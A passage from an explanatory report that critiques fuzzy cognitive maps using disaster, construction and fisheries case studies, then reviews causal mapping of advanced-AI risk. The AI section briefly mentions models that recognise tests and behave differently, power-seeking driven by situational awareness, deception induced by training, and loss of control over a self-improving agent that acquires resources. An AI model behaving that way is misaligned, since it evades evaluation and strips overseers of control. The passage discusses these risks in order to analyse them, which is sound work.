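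Each respondent could therefore rate 20 of the 90 possible links between factors. That averages about 23 ratings per link, with fewer for links between unpopular factors. Some weights look odd. For instance, low economic development has a weight of −0.23 on unsafe buildings, which implies that poorer places have fewer of them.

For the what-if runs, Bhattacharyya and colleagues set each factor to 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 59,049 combinations. For each one, they added the direct effects on the outcomes to the indirect effects that pass through one other factor. For example, disaster risk financing (money arranged for dealing with disasters) has a direct weight of −0.32 on the number of people affected. It also has a weight of −0.83 on unsafe buildings, which have a weight of 0.64 on people affected, so this route adds −0.83 × 0.64 = −0.53.

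Because the calculation only adds, a factor that goes from 0 to 1 makes the same difference in every combination. The last column of this table follows from the published weights:

| Factor | Direct effect on people affected | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Active civil protection | −0.61 | −2.45 |
| Available disaster risk financing | −0.32 | −2.31 |
| Better risk communication | −0.59 | −2.26 |
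| High preparedness | −0.57 | −2.03 |
| Unsafe infrastructure | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Unsafe buildings | 0.64 | 1.74 |
| Active community engagement | −0.46 | −1.66 |
| Vulnerable social groups | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Low economic development | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| High hazard exposure | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The indirect effects change the order a great deal. Exposure to the hazard has the largest direct effect but the smallest total effect, largely because the respondents thought that exposed places prepare more and arrange more funding. Financing moves from the smallest direct effect to the second-largest total. None of the 104 respondents had ranked it as the most important factor, so the map revealed an influence that was not visible in a simple vote. It is unclear whether the respondents would accept this conclusion, because the survey gave them no chance to see the combined map and discuss it.

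Bhattacharyya and colleagues then looked at the 124 combinations with the most extreme outcomes. None of them had fully active civil protection or fully available financing, which fits the totals in the table. They conclude that, in the respondents' view, a lack of these two "always" leads to catastrophe. This reverses the result, because both factors are at 0 in 6,561 of the combinations, and at most 124 of those, about 2%, were extreme.

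The paper also stresses that no single factor caused any of the extreme outcomes. This was almost inevitable, because the calculation adds up ten moderate contributions, and the sum is highest when several of them are high together. Unsafe infrastructure, the most harmful factor, adds 1.95 by itself to the figure for people affected, while the worst combination reaches 6.92. The finding therefore adds little evidence about real disasters.

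One column of the published matrix may also have the wrong sign. The fifth factor is labelled "low economic development" as a cause but "economic development" as an effect, and preparedness has a weight of 0.35 on it. If the respondents meant that preparedness improves development, the formula counts this improvement as making low development worse. Reversing the signs in the column changes the totals somewhat, but the top five factors stay in the same order.

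Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the map as exploratory and unsuitable for predictions, and acknowledge that some of its links are not causal. They note that most respondents had worked mainly in richer countries, where insurance and state agencies are more available. They also suggest that the respondents, who are arguably part of the civil protection community, see their own profession as fundamental.

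The study's what-if calculation is much simpler than the one in the construction example. It takes a single step and has no squashing function, so it never follows a feedback loop all the way round. Some loops in the matrix would be worth following, such as the vicious cycle in which unsafe infrastructure increases exposure to hazards (0.49) and exposure makes infrastructure less safe (0.38). Following this cycle would require a squashing function, because in the worst combination a single step already takes hazard exposure to 2.84 on a scale that should stop at 1.

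## How far can the numbers in a fuzzy map be trusted?

The numbers in a fuzzy causal map are useful for little more than comparing two runs of the same map, such as one with overtime and one without. Changing one weight or the squashing function can reverse even that comparison. Researchers have tended to test fuzzy maps against other maps or experts' opinions, which gives little evidence about how well the results match later events.

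### What does an activation of 0.46 mean?

In the construction example, a late supplier gives the delay a final activation of 0.46. This is not a 46% chance of a delay, because the calculation uses no data on how often projects run late. With tanh, an activation can also be negative, which a probability can't be. Activations also have no units, so 0.46 doesn't mean twice as much delay as 0.23.

Comparing different risks within one run is also doubtful. The cost overrun ends at 0.22, but that doesn't mean it is less serious than the delay. Part of the difference comes from the number of links between each risk and the supplier, because each link with a weight below 1 shrinks the effect that passes through it. Suppose the group replaced the link from errors to rework, which has a weight of 0.7, with two links of 0.7 each that pass through "inspectors reject the work". Their combined weight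 would be 0.49, so describing the same process in more detail would make the rework look milder.

The steps of the calculation have no fixed length in time. A late delivery might hold up a project the same day, while errors might take months to lead to rework, but the computer gives each effect one step. The extra statement about inspectors would also make the rework appear one step later, even though nothing about the project has changed. The dip in the delay at step 3 is therefore not a forecast for the third week, and a run can't show which risk will occur first.

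### One weight can reverse the advice

In the original run, the link from overtime to delay has a weight of −0.5, and stopping overtime raises the delay from 0.46 to 0.54. If the weight is −0.1, stopping overtime lowers the delay from 0.57 to 0.54. A manager who cares about the schedule should keep the overtime in the first case and stop it in the second, but nobody has measured the weight. The effect of stopping overtime reverses at a weight of about −0.2, which a group could reach just by averaging its estimates. If four experts say −0.5 and a fifth, thinking of the rework that tired staff cause, says 1, the average is −0.2.

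Experts may also estimate a factor's total effect when the calculation needs its effect per unit. *Informing network management using fuzzy cognitive maps*, by Baker, Holden and colleagues, gives the example of cats harming birds on an island. People there can see the total damage that 3,000 cats do, but the weight should describe the damage per cat, because the update rule multiplies it by a measure of how many cats there are. Baker and colleagues knew of no fuzzy-map study using expert knowledge that had avoided this mistake. Construction staff could easily make it too. If they call the effect of overtime on errors weak because their projects rarely use overtime, the rule multiplies a low weight by a low activation, counting the rarity twice.

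### So can the squashing function

The table repeats the overtime comparison with a standard sigmoid. The supplier is late in every run.

| Weight from overtime to delay | Squashing function | Delay with overtime | Delay without overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | tanh | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| −0.1 | tanh | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | sigmoid | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| −0.1 | sigmoid | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With the weight at −0.1, stopping the overtime comes out better under tanh, but keeping it comes out slightly better under the sigmoid. The results differ because the sigmoid keeps errors at 0.5 even without overtime, so stopping overtime removes hardly any rework. With the sigmoid, overtime helps the schedule unless its direct effect is weaker than about −0.01.

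The same quirk means that every sigmoid run needs a baseline, a run without the change being studied. With overtime back at its original weight of −0.5, the cost overrun is 0.65 whether the supplier is late or on time. Without the baseline, the late supplier's result would look alarming. The lateness adds less than 0.003 to the overrun, though it raises the delay from 0.50 to 0.64.

A sigmoid also has a steepness, which analysts usually set to 1. Baker and colleagues warn that results depend on it and suggest choosing it with this formula:

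`steepness = ln( p / (1 − p) ) / (L × p)`

L is the average number of links per node, and p is the highest activation a node with that many links can reach. Because p has no correct value, it is drawn at random between 0.9 and 0.9999. The construction map has eight links among six risks, so its steepness would be between about 1.8 and 6.9.

These problems also occur in real workshops. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* (Penn, Knight and colleagues, 2013) describes how 11 people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations around the Humber estuary in England spent one day mapping 16 factors that affect the replacement of fossil fuels by bio-based alternatives. The researchers ran the map with a linear function, which does no squashing, and later with a sigmoid. Finance ranked 13th with the linear function and 3rd with the sigmoid.

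Penn and colleagues also ran two scenarios that participants had proposed for the source of feedstock, the raw material for bio-based products. Feedstock availability rose in both scenarios with the sigmoid function, but fell or stayed the same with the linear one. They conclude that the choice of function could matter at least as much as the choice of scenario. The functions may not explain all of the difference, because the team also linked every factor to itself in the sigmoid runs, but only the factors without other causes in the linear runs.

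They suggest trusting the results that both functions give. On the original map, five factors, including bio-based energy production and jobs, ranked in the top seven under both functions. This is only mildly reassuring, since two unrelated rankings of 16 factors would share about three of their top seven on average (7 × 7 / 16).

### Do stakeholders' pooled maps match scientists' maps?

Some of the more direct tests of accuracy come from fisheries. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) asked whether people who use a natural resource could jointly describe it as well as scientists do. Aminpour Mohammadabadi's (2020) dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, reprints the study and gives the details. In north-western Germany, 135 anglers, 52 managers of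 angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers each drew a fuzzy map of what affects the number of northern pike. They started from a standard list of factors, such as spawning grounds, cormorants and angling pressure, and could add their own. The benchmark was a pooled map by 17 fisheries scientists.

The map that combined all three kinds of stakeholder came closest to the scientists' map, which was the benchmark. Of the strong links on either map, about 70% were on both. The figure was 53% to 63% for the maps that pooled only one kind of stakeholder, and about 30% for a map of random links. The researchers also ran 10,000 random what-if scenarios, and the combined map's results were again the closest to the scientists' on average.

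The benefit of mixing people depended heavily on how their maps were averaged. A simple average of all 218 maps scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging the maps within each kind of stakeholder and then taking the median of the three averages scored 0.65. With simple averaging, adding people beyond a certain number made the match worse, apparently because ideas that nearly everyone shared outweighed specialist knowledge. Anglers were 62% of the sample, so their maps counted most in the simple average. Similarly, a hospital that averages the maps of forty nurses and three suppliers will get something close to the nurses' map.

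The score of 0.65 may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried four methods for the second stage and the median did best against the same 17 scientists. But the other three scored between 0.56 and 0.62, so the advantage of working in two stages doesn't depend on using the median.

A second study used striped bass in Massachusetts. In the dissertation's version, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online, out of 300 people whom the researchers had selected from contact lists. Eight fisheries experts then rated four pooled maps without knowing whose they were:

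| Pooled map | Rating of the links | Rating of the what-if results |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds together | 65% | 75% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

These percentages come from opinions given on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", which the researchers rescaled to 0–1, so the 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the predictions came true. In the published version, *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021) also generated virtual groups at random from the data and compared their maps with a model used in ecosystem-based fishery management. Diverse groups did better on that test too.

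### Is agreement with scientists a test of truth?

Neither fisheries study checked the maps' predictions against later counts of fish. Agreement with scientists is still some evidence that a map is right, because if two informed groups draw very different maps, at least one must be wrong. But two groups can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from the same sources. In Germany, anglers must take a 30-hour course to get a fishing licence, and 85% of the fisheries managers in the pike study had trained for that role. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the courses teach. Everyone also started with the same standard list of factors, which would have made the maps more alike.

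Aminpour and his co-authors acknowledged most of this in the pike study. They did not claim that the scientists' map was the best available science, and they left open whether a crowd can judge the state of a fish stock or the size of a sustainable catch. Michigan State University's press release, *Fishing communities can model ecosystems as accurately as scientific experts*, is much less cautious and quotes Aminpour on the crowd's "incredible scientific accuracy".

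The history of the data is another reason for some caution. Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues recount in *A long road to shared understanding* that they collected the anglers' maps in 2010 for a different project, which then changed course. The idea of comparing a crowd with scientists came years later. Reusing data is respectable, but researchers who already have the maps can choose among many ways of measuring a match. The result would be more convincing if it were repeated in a new fishery, with the measures fixed beforehand.

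Newer work still doesn't show that numbers people agree on are correct. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (2025) found that diverse groups gave better pooled judgements about the state and trend of the bonefish stock, but not about the effects that a fuzzy map computes, which those judgements didn't cover. *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures* (2025) describes a test in which the right answer is known to be the five-node map of dolphins and a shark. Each of three imaginary experts leaves out one node, and the method is meant to compensate for the omissions. Because the right answer is a fuzzy map, the test can't show whether such a map describes real dolphins.

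The stroke example by Adigun and colleagues has the same limitation, because they compared their simulated experts only with the combined map, not with patient records. The altered maps behaved very differently. One always settled at a single fixed point, while another had a repeating cycle of three steps. A hospital that wanted to rely on such a map would need to know which one, if any, was accurate for its patients.

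### Does fuzzy arithmetic beat a simple average?

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence on experts' judgements of safety risks, particularly the risk of major accidents. They concluded that combining several experts' estimates almost always improves a forecast, but found no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated methods combine estimates better than simple methods do.

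Averaging helps when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose a jar holds 250 marbles and two people guess 240 and 270. Their errors are 10 and 20, but their average guess of 255 is only 5 out. If they guess 260 and 280, their average guess is 20 out, which is no better than the average error from picking one guess at random. An analyst could correct for the shared error only if they knew its direction, and nobody knows that for a rare accident.

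The review doesn't mention fuzzy causal maps by name, and it concerns estimates of how likely accidents are. A fuzzy map has the further job of working out how effects spread. The finding applies most directly to the step in which analysts combine the experts' weights. An organisation would need separate evidence before it chose the rules for handling dissenters by Stylios and Groumpos or Adigun and colleagues over a plain average. (The two-stage average in the pike study doesn't contradict the review, because it is still a simple method.)

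The lack of evidence that Rae and Alexander report doesn't prove that the complicated methods fail. They worry that such methods make an assessment look more valid without making it more accurate, and that this adds to experts' overconfidence. They would prefer assessments to describe risks more and quantify them less, which is an argument for leaving the weights off the map.

They also conclude that experts' judgement plausibly deserves special standing on well-understood local causal mechanisms, but not on rare events, where experts get little feedback on whether they were right. This helps to show which parts of a fuzzy map deserve more trust. A site manager who has watched tired crews make mistakes may know a lot about the link from overtime to errors. She is much less likely to know how far a late supplier raises costs once every loop on the map has had its effect, which is the kind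 of effect the final activations estimate.

Splitting a hard forecast into easier pieces might still help, because errors in the pieces can cancel out. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence that it does. The structure that joins the pieces can also be wrong, as it was when the construction map had no link from delay to cost.

### What do defenders of fuzzy maps reply?

Baker and colleagues accept that the weights are uncertain and conclude that analysts should vary them, which they say people rarely do. Their example is Christmas Island, an Australian territory where feral cats and black rats threaten native animals. They kept only the sign of each link, drew its strength at random, and discarded any set of weights that contradicted three things the experts were confident about, such as that cats harm rats more than thrushes benefit cats. Once they had 100,000 acceptable sets, they used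 each one to compare removing the cats with removing both cats and rats.

Removing the cats alone moderately helped many species, but the rats then slightly harmed nocturnal insects and fruit. Removing both helped most species much more, and only kestrels clearly did worse, probably because they lost prey. These results do not depend on any one guess about the weights. Counting the island's animals before and after a real removal could also show whether the results are right.

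The same method works on the construction example. With tanh, overtime increases the delay only if its direct effect is smaller than roughly the product of the three weights on the route through errors and rework. If all four weights are equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1, this happens in about one set of weights in eight, because three such numbers have an average product of 1/8. In the other seven, overtime reduces the delay. The one-in-eight figure depends on the range the analyst chose and on every arrow being right, so it is not the probability that overtime is harmful. But if the company's records show that overtime has always gained more hours than were lost to rework, the group can discard the sets that contradict the records, and overtime reduces the delay in all the rest.

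Penn and colleagues defend fuzzy maps mainly as a way to learn. A run lets people check whether their beliefs about single links fit with their beliefs about the whole system. In the Humber runs, for example, the availability of land came out as one of the least important factors, although it is highly controversial in the region. Either the map had left something out or the participants were overestimating the importance of land, and the group can discuss which it was without believing any of the numbers.

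This is probably the strongest case for fuzzy maps, but Penn and colleagues recognise a weakness in it. If a surprise comes from the squashing function, people may "correct" a map that was right. They suggest letting participants choose a suitable function for each link, for example one that has no effect until the cause passes a threshold. That could capture how people think a link works, but it would take more of their time and add more unmeasured numbers. A simpler safeguard is to run the map with two functions before showing the group anything, and to point out which surprises appear in both.

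The remaining defence of fuzzy maps is that there is often no better option. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping as a tool to define management objectives*, a paper on restoring ecosystems, says that validated quantitative models are the best way to predict the effects of management, but that limits on time and data often make them impractical. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* notes that many variables are hard to measure precisely, and recommends fuzzy maps for combining different people's knowledge when they have to make a joint decision.

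A lack of data is a good reason to accept a rough method, but the results will still be rough. If the runs agree on a direction, a group can reasonably use it as one argument among several. If they disagree, the group would do better to find which weight causes the disagreement and learn what it can about that link. For the construction company, this might take a few days with the timesheets from its last three projects.

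## How has causal mapping been used for risks from advanced AI?

Researchers have recommended causal mapping for risks from advanced AI more often than they have used it. The most detailed example shows steps towards more capable AI rather than risks, and two researchers drew all its arrows themselves. No leading AI developer appears to have published a causal map of its risks, though some may have drawn one privately.

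### Why recommend it to AI companies?

Koessler and Schuett started from the IEC's catalogue and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They left out techniques that cover only a company's own business risks or that neglect unlikely disasters. They also left out most techniques for checking hardware, and those for making people reliable at routine tasks, because a routine slip by an employee does not yet seem able to cause an AI catastrophe. They favoured techniques that deal with interactions, combine people's views and clarify future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques because AI catastrophes have no track record, so causal mapping's lack of probabilities counted against it less than it might have elsewhere.

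Ten techniques remained, and Koessler and Schuett gave causal mapping the middle of three ratings. They recommended three others more strongly: risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions, see one another's reasoning and then answer again.

One proposed use is to map how dangerous capabilities and tendencies affect one another. For example, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) might make a model more likely to seek power. If the map has arrows from one capability to several others, a company could test for that capability first.

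They expect mapping to be particularly helpful for analyzing competition between companies, and suggest mapping the effects of external audits. Such a map might help show whether companies should announce an audit before or after it happens, and whether auditors should publish their findings.

In a small invented map, company A skips safety tests, so it releases its model sooner and company B falls behind. B then skips its own tests to catch up, which puts A behind, and A cuts more tests. Every link is plus, so this is a vicious cycle. Suppose auditors then publish their findings. The publicity might deter A from skipping tests, but if a bad report drives away A's customers, A falls further behind and has more reason to skip tests next time. The people designing the audit can't tell from the map which effect is larger, but they can see that they need to find out.

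One of these links has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choice. The participants were playing a game, so the result supports the direction of the link but gives little idea of how strong it is in real companies.

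Koessler and Schuett name three limits of the technique: workshops can be hard to facilitate, most software costs money, and the map gives no likelihoods. They also call it relatively simple and not very time-consuming. That seems optimistic for a subject as broad as catastrophic AI risk, given that the SysRisk project ran short of time even though it had 12 months and drafts prepared in advance.

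They also suggest that keeping contributors anonymous in the software might let experts from rival companies work together with less worry about revealing business secrets. But anonymity hides only who wrote a statement. If one company has discovered that a particular training method makes models deceptive, an expert who adds this to a shared map still reveals it to rivals.

### A map of early warning signs

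In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) used a causal map to look for early warning signs of transformative AI, AI that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck on the way to an important later milestone.

Their full method has experts from several fields draw the map together and vote if they can't agree. The trial was much more modest, taking its milestones from interviews with 25 experts. According to Cremer and Whittlestone's earlier account in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), 14 worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others came from fields such as psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience.

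The interviewees named the main limitations that kept deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, from reaching human-level performance. Asking about limitations was sensible because the interviewees could draw on their work instead of having to predict the future. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into 34 milestones, such as causal reasoning and common sense.

They then drew the arrows themselves and describe the result as "far from definitive". An arrow means that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely. All the arrows are positive, so the map can't show one capability holding back another.

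The 2020 version identified two central capabilities, and the 2021 version added a third:

- **Symbol-like representations** are abstract descriptions whose parts an AI system can separate and reuse. Cremer and Whittlestone thought they would help with grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and memory.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and use it in new tasks.
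- **Positing unobservables**, the 2021 addition, is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

These choices depend partly on how finely the map divides the milestones. The node for representations appears to combine three of the 34 milestones, which would also combine their arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone explain five arrows out of flexible memory. Two of these go to "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data", which are almost the same ability, and merging them would leave four arrows. They acknowledge that some milestones may be the same, because they kept each interviewee's wording. In a workshop, a facilitator could have asked the experts what they meant.

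Cremer and Whittlestone called their 2020 map a fuzzy cognitive map, but its arrows have no weights, so it is an ordinary causal map. They liked the fuzzy version because it can handle imprecise links and analysts can extend it into a simulation. They left adding weights to future work with experts, and doubted that weights would be very useful on such an abstract map. By 2021 they were more cautious, warning that numbers on very broad questions "might communicate a false sense of certainty". They thought numbers could still help in narrower areas with more evidence.

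### How well has the map held up?

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to learn the method's accuracy is to try it and track its predictions. By late 2026, AI systems had clearly reached several of the 34 milestones. These systems can write grammatical text, understand long documents, answer open questions about images and prove mathematical theorems, including some that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

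It is harder to say whether the three central capabilities have appeared:

| Central capability | Has it appeared by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Positing unobservables | Largely. Models reason about people's intentions and other things they can't observe directly. |
| Flexible memory | At least partly. AI agents can save notes and use them in later tasks, but it is debatable whether this is what the interviewees meant. |
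| Symbol-like representations | Unclear. The milestone describes how a system works internally, so good performance can't settle it. |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, contains an example of the first. Models increasingly recognise that a task is a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. To do this, a model has to infer something about the task's purpose that nobody has told it.

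The map has done less well as an early warning system. It has arrows from symbol-like representations to grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI systems now have both of those abilities. Either the representations came first and few people noticed, or AI developed by a route that is not on the map. In either case, a regulator watching for symbol-like representations would have had no clear warning. The map is also hard to prove wrong, because its arrows mean only "more likely" and it has no dates.

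This test used a preliminary map made by two people, so it doesn't show that the full method would fail. The 2020 paper also suggested developing ways to measure progress on the canaries, which would have made them much more useful. A group repeating the exercise should probably reject any milestone unless its members can say how they would know it had happened.

Researchers now tend to name milestones that are easier to check. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most common concrete near-term milestone was coding ability. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another wanted a tenfold boost to researchers' productivity. Several pointed to growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, from 30 minutes to one hour to 40 hours. These interviews were about AI that automates AI research, so the milestones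 would have differed somewhat anyway. Even these milestones are quickly becoming outdated, since leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone also sketch how to map a specific harm, the manipulation of voters. Organisers would ask people who run online political campaigns which technical limits hold them back, then have experts map the milestones that would remove those limits. For the illustration, they assumed the main limit was that bots conversed too poorly to keep people talking to them. Chatbots now converse fluently, but a map of language milestones can't show how much this changes elections. A risk map would also need statements about whether voters see the messages, believe them and change their votes.

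Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that a map of AI milestones could speed up progress by highlighting important research goals. A company's map of how dangerous capabilities enable one another would carry the same risk, which is a good reason not to publish every detail.

### Feedback loops in regulation

In 2023, Stephanie Losi drew a map much closer to risk analysis, showing feedback loops in AI regulation. Losi writes a newsletter about risk and has a background in risk management, according to Sidestack's directory entry *Risk Musings*. Koessler and Schuett describe one link in the map as running from ineffective regulation to lower support for new regulation.

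If lower support then leads to weaker rules, this is a vicious cycle. But ineffective regulation also lets harms continue, which might make the public demand stricter rules. As with overtime in the construction example, the signs don't show which path is stronger, so a government might learn more by looking at what happened to public support after weak rules in another industry.

A 2026 project, *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, covers similar topics in more detail with a three-layer model. The bottom layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These forces lead to present and future harms in the middle layer, which affect the political response in the top layer. In the top layer, industry influence, activism and public concern shape regulation, which then affects AI development.

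If more harm brings tighter regulation and tighter regulation slows development, the main loop is balancing. This loop would work best for harms that build up gradually and visibly. The public and regulators would have no time to react to a catastrophe that came without smaller warnings.

### Does official guidance include it?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives non-exhaustive tables of methods for identifying, analysing and evaluating AI risks. The tables include seven of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett reviewed. They leave out checklists and the IEC's two techniques for dependencies and interactions, which are causal mapping and cross-impact analysis. However, they do include system safety analysis, which examines how hazards can emerge from interactions between technical components, people and their surroundings.

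Inconsistent terminology makes it harder to tell how widely people use causal mapping. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "causal mapping techniques" among methods not yet widely used in AI risk assessment, but its examples are bow-tie diagrams and event trees. An event tree branches from a single starting event, and neither diagram is designed to show feedback loops.

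Touzet and colleagues give a bow tie diagram for AI that shows how the format leaves out feedback loops. Its central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. "Rapid, recursive self-improvement" is one of the causes on the left, and the AI acquiring new resources is one of the consequences on the right. On a causal map, self-improvement would be a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. An arrow could also run from the new resources back to the AI's capabilities, because the resources could make the AI more capable and control still harder to regain.

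*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, includes causal mapping. Its example uses two milestones from Cremer and Whittlestone's map, "concept formation" and "flexible memory", so the catalogue is further evidence that people recommend the technique, but not that anyone has used it again.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). A developer could presumably use a causal map as part of this work, although a map alone wouldn't provide the risk estimates that the code also requires.

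Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and compared two leading proposals for modelling AI risk. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios, and the other uses Bayesian networks, which can't contain loops. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) leaves network models with feedback loops to future research. So specialists who want to include loops have mostly not done so.

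Developers publish safety frameworks that describe their risk assessments and the safeguards they plan for more capable models. According to the 2026 safety report, many developers say they use threat modelling, a structured way of working out how a risk could become real, and some include basic risk matrices. A threat model can contain many of the same causes as a causal map, but it often follows one route at a time, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack. The report also notes limited visibility into how companies identify and manage risks in practice, so the lack of published causal maps is weak evidence about what they do internally.

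Ordinary AI risk workshops may stop at a list of risks, whereas a causal mapping group would go on to draw links between them. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses data from eight workshops designed to resemble the early sessions that companies and public institutions commonly hold. In groups of four to seven, 45 AI practitioners spent an hour and three-quarters brainstorming the risks of chatbot companions and came up with 244 in total.

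### What is harder about mapping AI?

A map of AI risks goes out of date unusually fast. Koessler and Schuett recommend updating maps as knowledge grows, and suggest reviewing risk taxonomies every three or six months, which seems reasonable for maps too. Precise wording would help, because a vague statement like "AI agents have limited autonomy" can stay on a map for years without anyone questioning it. It is easier to notice when "AI agents can't work unsupervised for a whole day" has become false. When a statement changes, the group also needs to check the arrows connected to it, because a new link can turn a minor node into a central one.

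AI experts also often disagree about whether a causal link exists at all, which happens less in most other projects. Construction managers, for example, may argue about how much rework overtime causes, but few would deny that tired staff make mistakes. Cremer and Whittlestone cite a survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. Jackson and colleagues point out that people dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers.

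A single negotiated map would hide these disputes. It may be better for each broadly like-minded group to draw its own map, and then for everyone to look for safeguards that help on every map. For example, some experts may think dangerous behaviour would appear suddenly and others that it would develop gradually, but both might support better security for a model's files.

The people who know most about the newest systems are also hard to recruit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only nine of the 227 experts whose type of employer was recorded worked for frontier AI companies. Two participants in the interviews on automating AI research raised the possibility that companies might keep their best models for internal use. If they do, a group of outsiders could end up mapping the risks of systems that the companies have already replaced.

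A company could avoid this problem by mapping its own models with its own staff. But it would still struggle to map competition, where Koessler and Schuett expect mapping to help most, because half of the loop consists of its rivals' decisions. Each company knows what would make it cut its own safety tests but can only guess what would make its rivals cut theirs. A regulator could ask each company in confidence about its own half and combine the answers, though it would have to check that the companies all meant the same thing by "falling behind".
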